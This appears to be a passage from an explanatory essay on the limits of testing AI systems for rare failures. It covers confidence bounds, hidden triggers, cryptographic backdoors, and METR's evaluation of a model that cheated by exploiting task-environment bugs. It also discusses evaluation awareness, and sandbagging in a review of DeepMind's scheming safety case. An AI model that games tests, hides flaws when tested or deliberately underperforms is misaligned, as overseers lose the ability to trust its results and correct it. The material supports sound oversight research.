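This is better for soundness than leaving the liar untrained, but a newly retrained verifier has the advantage of being trained last. A soundness guarantee has to hold even when the liar is trained last, so the figure to report is how often a liar freshly trained against the final verifier beats it.

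## How many tests would it take to rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a developer trains a liar against the final verifier, runs 1,000 test debates, and the liar loses every one. These losses only let the developer estimate an upper bound on how often this liar would win on questions like those in the test. They can't prove the claim that the verifier never accepts a false answer, although a single win would have refuted it.

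### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single test ends in failure. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. A system with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least one of these tests. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the system's failure rate is below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on how plausible higher rates were before testing.

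| Failure rate to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

The last row is the standard, per hour of flight, that safety engineers apply to catastrophic aircraft failures. All the figures assume that no test fails. If one does, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, and fixing the fault produces a new system that needs new tests.

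Real tests often support a weaker bound than 3/n. A thousand rewordings of ten questions provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests. If the person scoring the tests overlooks half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so one harmless answer doesn't show that every answer to the same request would be harmless. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

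### When the inputs change

The bound applies only to the kind of inputs the developer tested. Suppose one contract in 10,000 in a test collection contains the unusual indemnity that the lawyer always approves by mistake. A test on 3,000 contracts has a 74% chance of including no such contracts. If it includes none, the developer reports a failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct for that collection. But a client whose contracts all contain the indemnity will see a failure on every contract.

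Let f(x) be the probability of failure on input x, T(x) the frequency of x in testing, and U(x) its frequency in use. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, then

Σ U(x)f(x) ≤ w × Σ T(x)f(x)

The bound of 3/n therefore becomes 3w/n. For the client with the indemnity, w is 10,000 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules out no failure rate. If an input occurs in use but could never occur in testing, no value of w is large enough.

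Even a harmless-looking rewording can make a failure far more likely. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries, but one of the rewordings raised this rate to 19%.

### A failure behind a hidden condition

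*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that misbehave only under a trigger condition that is rare in testing and common in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all winter. Let ε be the frequency of the trigger in testing, δ its frequency in use, and m the number of tests. The tester sees only inputs and outputs, and tries to estimate the average loss in use, where loss ranges from 0 to 1.

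A passive tester draws inputs at random from the test collection. Compare a car that drives well in snow with one that crashes in it, and suppose that they behave identically otherwise. The tester can't tell them apart until a test includes snow, and the chance that none does is

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≈ e^(−mε)

In m tests with a trigger rate of ε, the tester can expect to meet the trigger mε times. If the trigger rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of never meeting the trigger is 90% with 10,000 tests, 37% with 100,000 tests (where mε is 1), and 5% with 300,000 tests, as in the rule of three.

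Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the tester's average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in 10% of inputs in use and always causes the maximum loss, while other inputs cause none. The true loss is then 0 for the safe model and 10% for the unsafe one. For 100,000 tests, the theorem gives an average error of at least 0.9 percentage points. A direct calculation gives a higher figure. If the tester meets no trigger and reports a loss of r, the average error is r for the safe model and 0.37 × (10% − r) for the unsafe one. The best compromise is r = 2.7%, which makes both errors 2.7 points.

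An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers, as an investigator follows up a suspicious reply. To defeat this tester, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random. Each possible input is a trigger with probability ε, and the answers to earlier tests give no clue about the next one. However cleverly the tester chooses, m tests then meet the trigger with probability at most mε, and the average error is at least

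(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This guarantee is much weaker because it contains ε instead of δ. A trigger scattered in this way is on average as rare in use as in testing, so it adds little to the risk. With ε at 1 in 100,000, L = 1 and 10,000 tests, the guaranteed error is about two in a million, and with 100,000 tests it is zero.

Srivastava uses cryptography to make a trigger that comes up often in use but that an adaptive tester can't find. A trapdoor function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves if the function turns π into x. Users with the key can produce such an input every time, while a tester without it has almost no chance of finding one in any feasible number of tests. The theorem also requires that the tester can't compute the function, because otherwise they could pick any π and calculate the matching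 x. If the function can be kept secret, so can a long random password, which would hide the behaviour equally well without any unproven assumption.

These theorems concern worst cases and, as Srivastava acknowledges, don't imply that ordinary training produces such models, though someone could plant a trigger, or a model might learn to recognise tests. They also assume that the unsafe model gives no sign of its trigger on other inputs, which may be too pessimistic for real networks. The paper is a single-author preprint with some mistakes in its secondary results. For example, in an extension to triggers that only partly change the output, the bound for adaptive testers becomes zero in the case where it should match the main theorem. The result for passive testers is reliable because it follows from the short calculation above.

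Srivastava also argues for looking inside the model, and analyses a probe that detects the trigger from the model's internal workings. For a probe that is right 90% of the time, the theorem requires about 62,000 inputs to estimate the loss to within five percentage points with 95% probability. But this tester also has a sample of the inputs in actual use, which the black-box testers lack, and in this comparison knowing those inputs helps far more than looking inside the model. Anyone with such a sample who can score the model's outputs could run the model on about 740 of the inputs and average the losses.

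### Searching for failures

A tester can search for failures with an optimiser, a program that repeatedly changes an input to make failure more likely, rather than wait for them to turn up by chance. One failure found this way is enough to show that the system can fail, but what a failed search shows depends on how good the search was. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser may look at the wrong kind of input or get stuck before it reaches the worst one. It may also find failures so rare that they would never occur in practice.

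Some failures cannot be found by any feasible search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, consider a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that hash's probability, about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Importance sampling turns a successful search into an estimate. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. With p as the original distribution, k draws, and h(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

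(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose the indemnity appears in one contract in a million. The tester builds a sample of 1,000 contracts in which half contain it, and the lawyer wrongly approves 400 of those. Each of these failures has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million, so the estimated failure rate is 400 × 0.000002/1,000, or 0.8 in a million. Ordinary testing would need millions of contracts to measure this rate.

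Angell and colleagues apply the method to a model's outputs. They alter the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) to make harmful answers more likely, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4.

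The estimate is correct on average if q can produce every failure that p can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how it can still be misleading in practice when q gives too little probability to some of those failures. The estimate is too low if no such failure appears in the sample, and any that does appear has an enormous weight. A tester who knows about the indemnity but not about a second dangerous clause will usually get a figure that is precise but too small.

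Other methods start from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes spending more of the sampling budget on partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. This helps only if the early part of an answer gives some sign that the event is coming.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that testing hasn't yet produced. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Even if no query has triggered the behaviour, some come closer than others. The forecast fits a line to the ten highest values and extends it to a larger number of queries. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the line has the form

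log(1/n) = a × [−log(−log Q(n))] + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast assumes that this continues, so at 100,000 queries the exponent is 4 × (2/3)² ≈ 1.8. The worst query would then succeed about once in 60 attempts.

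The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes less compute than sampling full answers. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off.

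The method assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and that the trend continues beyond the data. The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. The method would fail completely if the model had a hidden trigger and behaved perfectly without it, because no test query would come closer to failure than any other, so there would be no trend to extend.

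### Estimating from the inside

Wu and Hilton suggest dealing with hidden triggers by estimating the probability of a catastrophic output on a very wide collection of inputs, which gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in use. The ratio w is then finite but huge. If w is a million, showing that the failure rate in use is below 1 in 1,000 requires showing that the rate on the wide collection is below 1 in a billion. Ordinary testing would need three billion passes to show this, so the proposal depends on finding a better way to estimate tiny probabilities.

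The experiments used language models of one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a particular word fragment was the model's top prediction. Its true probability, measured with 4.3 billion runs, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

One of the methods can estimate the probability of a failure without observing one. It splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines each first part with each second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the failure requires both parts to be unusually high, and each is high once in 10,000 runs. The sample will contain about 6.6 high values of each part, and so about 43 artificial runs with both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. This estimate is right if the parts are independent, but too low if they tend to be high together.

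Importance sampling was more accurate than recombining the activations, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment and found that importance sampling often gave the rarest events a probability of zero, while recombining the activations tended to overestimate their probability.

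Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages. If one activation in ten passes each stage, an event with probability one in 100 million takes eight stages, and passing each one is common enough to measure. The method was usually the most accurate when they penalised high and low estimates about equally, but it did worse than recombination when they penalised low estimates much more heavily. For a catastrophic failure, an overseer would probably prefer the method that overestimates, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. Their method also relies on a fitted model of how activations vary, and they traced some severe underestimates to errors in that model.

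*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates how averages, correlations and more complicated statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Ordinary sampling with the same computation would nearly always return zero.

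Wu and colleagues studied untrained networks with random weights, using inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. They hope eventually to train models to reduce the estimated probability of a disaster, even if the disaster never occurs in the training data. They leave trained networks and networks designed by an adversary as open problems, and think both will probably require a record of how the weights were produced. These open problems would include models with a hidden trigger.

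## Can tests be trusted when the system can recognise them or hide a flaw?

A clean test result is reassuring only if the tests would have exposed a flaw. Tests may miss a flaw because whoever made the model hid it with cryptography, or because the model can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test.

### Flaws hidden by whoever trained the model

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers a model with a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer on specially altered inputs. With a secret key, the company can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

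Let h be an honest model and h̃ the backdoored version. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can turn any h into an h̃ such that, for every tester with feasible computing power who can put questions to both models,

Pr[the tester finds an x with h̃(x) ≠ h(x)] is negligible

"Negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length. The theorem assumes secure digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It lets the tester compare the system with an honest copy, which a real bank would not have. Even if the bank obtains altered versions of applications it chooses, it cannot work out how to alter a new one.

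Every applicant who pays the company would still get a loan, however many ordinary applications the bank tests. The theorem assumes a dishonest maker who holds the key and controls what the model computes, so it doesn't show that honest training produces such flaws.

The bank might also ask for the model's weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even this doesn't help for two simple kinds of model. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. No feasible program can then tell the model from one trained honestly, even if the company also hands over the random numbers. These results assume that certain problems, about lattices in one case and random graphs in the other, are hard to solve. Both kinds of model are far simpler than a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether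 the same can be done with other popular training methods.

A bank that can't detect a backdoor might still prevent one by supplying the random numbers for training and requiring a proof that the company followed the agreed training method. This takes the company considerably more work than training alone. It suits a company that supplies only computing power, but if the bank is paying for expertise, there may be no agreed method to check.

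### Catching the trigger as it arrives

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* mostly concerns a defender who has to judge a whole model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender who has the full model can instead flag a triggering input at the moment it arrives. They define a game over a fixed class of functions:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest function f and a distribution of inputs.
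2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* that disagrees with f at x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which it is.

The trigger must be drawn at random because, if the attacker could choose it first, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender could not tell which was which.

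A defender with unlimited computing power can record the function's answers on random inputs and predict from these what it should answer on the suspicious one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer. Small samples rarely include an input on which f\* differs from f, so the predictions mostly follow the honest function. The best possible chance of winning is

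max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers, and Θ hides a constant factor. In the proof, the defender is wrong with probability at most about 15dε. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, this bound is 1.5%. With the same d and ε of one in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

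This defence generally takes exponential time. A feasible defence exists if a feasible algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no feasible defence does noticeably better than guessing, even if it can examine the whole circuit. That theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs was the original.

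Some defences need no learning. A decision tree reaches its answer by asking yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a uniformly random input reaches 20 or more questions with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Suppose a backdoor changes the tree's answer on fewer than one input in a trillion. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that takes the same two paths as the trigger, so those paths must contain at least 40 questions in total. The trigger is a random input for the honest tree, so it almost certainly reaches fewer than 20 questions there. It must then reach more than 20 in the backdoored tree, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions on its path.

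*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) helps narrow down who could plant a cryptographic backdoor. It considers attackers whose secret rule enters training only through the labels on some of the examples. Any training procedure that picks up the rule this way is itself a feasible method of learning it, so these attackers can't install a rule that is infeasible to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and get an equally good copy. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

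This single-author preprint is reassuring about outsiders who can only mislabel data, but it does not cover a company that controls the weights or the random numbers. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and as Kaneko acknowledges, access to the weights doesn't supply them. Christiano and colleagues describe a different approach, removing a backdoor without finding it, but the methods they mention cover only simple classes, such as almost linear functions.

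### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell tests from real use can pass the tests and misbehave later, even without a secret key. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for this danger. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained model is hard to decipher in a looser sense.

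OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, the rate at which a model recognises that it is in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. In June 2026, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, observed substantial evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no rate.

Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises and misbehaves at rate f when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises a share a of n tests, only the remaining n(1 − a) can expose it, and the rule of three becomes

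f ≤ 3 / (n(1 − a))

If the share of tests the model recognises, a, rises from 2% to 20.6%, the bound for 3,000 tests weakens only from 0.10% to 0.13%. If the model recognised 99.9% of the tests, the bound would be 100%, which rules out nothing. The tester also has to know a, which is difficult because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Models sometimes behave worse when they recognise a test. The post *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes cases in which Google's Gemini worked out that a situation was artificial and then took more undesired actions. It often treated the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is in real use, so testers need to know what the model thought the test was for.

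### One model, three results

METR faced a more basic problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which was how to score a model that cheats. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

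| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Scoring cheats as failures ignores that the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes gives it credit for work it avoided. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the top of the interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

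METR still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test suite contributed little to it.

METR found it partly reassuring that this misbehaviour came to light, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that monitoring never raises a false alarm. A clean record lowers that chance to about 2.4% if monitoring exposes 90% of such models, but only to about 18% if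 it exposes 10%.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

### Reviewing a claim that a model cannot scheme

Test results have to support a much stronger claim when a developer uses them to argue that a model is incapable of causing harm. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, present a safety case of this kind from Google DeepMind. It concerns scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. An inability argument avoids the harder task of showing that the model has good goals. It goes like this:

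severe harm through scheming ⇒ top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness

the model lacks at least one of these abilities

therefore the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming

The developers used five tests of stealth (getting around oversight unnoticed) and eleven of situational awareness (reasoning about oneself and one's surroundings in order to act on them). They conclude that a model that fails these tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming in real use.

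The argument is logically valid, so the dispute is about its premises. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the argument as applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the evidence does not adequately support either premise.

The first premise relies on an analogy with employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues found no real evidence for this beyond a short paragraph. They point to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million. Neither required stealth. The examples show that ordinary oversight can miss a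 disastrous change, but both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion threshold that Barrett and colleagues use for severe harm. They argue more convincingly that an AI system might work too fast, or produce too much, for people to review.

The second premise is that poor test results show the model lacks the ability in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They think only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. The tests also mainly examined the model alone, although a deployed system may have tools, memory and information that make up for what the model lacks. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the results moderately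 support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably do what the tests measured, but only weakly support the claim that it couldn't do so in deployment.

Barrett and colleagues also object that the safety case's argument is circular. A model with enough awareness of its situation could fail the tests deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The failures show inability only if the model isn't sandbagging, and assuming that it can't sandbag comes close to assuming the conclusion. The objection is serious because the argument relies almost entirely on test scores. A developer could weaken the objection with other evidence, such as from studying the model's internal workings or trying to draw out hidden abilities, but Barrett and colleagues found no such measures in the safety case. They see a similar circularity in the company's use of AI to help build the systems that are supposed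 to oversee AI.

According to Barrett and colleagues, systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method can establish this by black-box testing alone. This standard only partly fits the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability. If the model cannot do something, a few well-chosen tests may be better evidence than a billion routine ones. But if it might be holding back, the tests show only how it behaved on those occasions, and the standard becomes much more relevant.

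Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and they attribute its gaps to the state of the field. They judge it by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

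Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. According to an update to its 2025 announcement of the framework, the company introduced tracked capability levels on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review.

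### What access to the inside adds

METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can reveal that a model has recognised a test or plans to cheat. It becomes much less useful if the developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, because the model may learn to hide its intentions. METR credits OpenAI for not doing this.

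An overseer with access to the weights can look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, much as a defender can count the questions in a decision tree. Christiano and colleagues think a defence that detects how a model concludes it is in training might also work against deceptive models. They are less confident in defences that train a new model, since similar training may have produced the deception.

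Few mechanistic defences exist, and plausible ones can fail. One idea is to flag any input that sends an unusual combination of signals to some gate in a logical formula. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a backdoored formula differs from the honest one only on a single trigger input, yet each possible combination of signals occurs at every gate on at least an eighth of random inputs. The trigger therefore produces no unusual combination at any gate, and this check misses it.

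Training records could help to detect a flaw hidden in a model's weights. In the theorem about obfuscated circuits, a defender who had the original secret key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the training data and other details of a training run might play a similar role for an AI model. Records could also help to exclude a planted backdoor if an outsider supplied the random numbers and could check that the developer trained the model as stated. But that check would verify only how the developer trained the model, and even honest training could produce a model that behaves badly outside tests.

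Access to the developer's own monitoring matters because, as METR points out, a tester who sees only the finished model can't verify whether training removed its bad behaviour or taught it to evade the monitors. Barrett and colleagues recommend that trusted reviewers be able to run tests themselves, read logs, see how monitors perform in practice and change the prompts.

### Why run imperfect tests?

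The theorems about hidden flaws concern flaws planted by an expert attacker, but many failures come from carelessness or from training that went slightly wrong. Nobody has hidden those failures, so a test may find them quickly. METR's tests exposed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating even though the model showed signs of knowing about the test environment.

A model that tries to hide a flaw has to succeed in every test. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real. Each test then has a one in 1,000 chance of catching it, and 3,000 independent tests have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The tester would still have to check that the model wasn't treating the test as a game.

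The main argument against imperfect tests is that a pass can create false confidence and lead a developer to relax other safeguards. That is a reason to limit what a developer may conclude from a pass. Barrett and colleagues describe testing in traditional safety engineering as one source of evidence alongside formal analysis, operating experience, scrutiny of the design and independent assessment. They accept that two of DeepMind's stealth tests, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitor, provided real evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they object to treating the model's poor results as proof of what it could not do in deployment.
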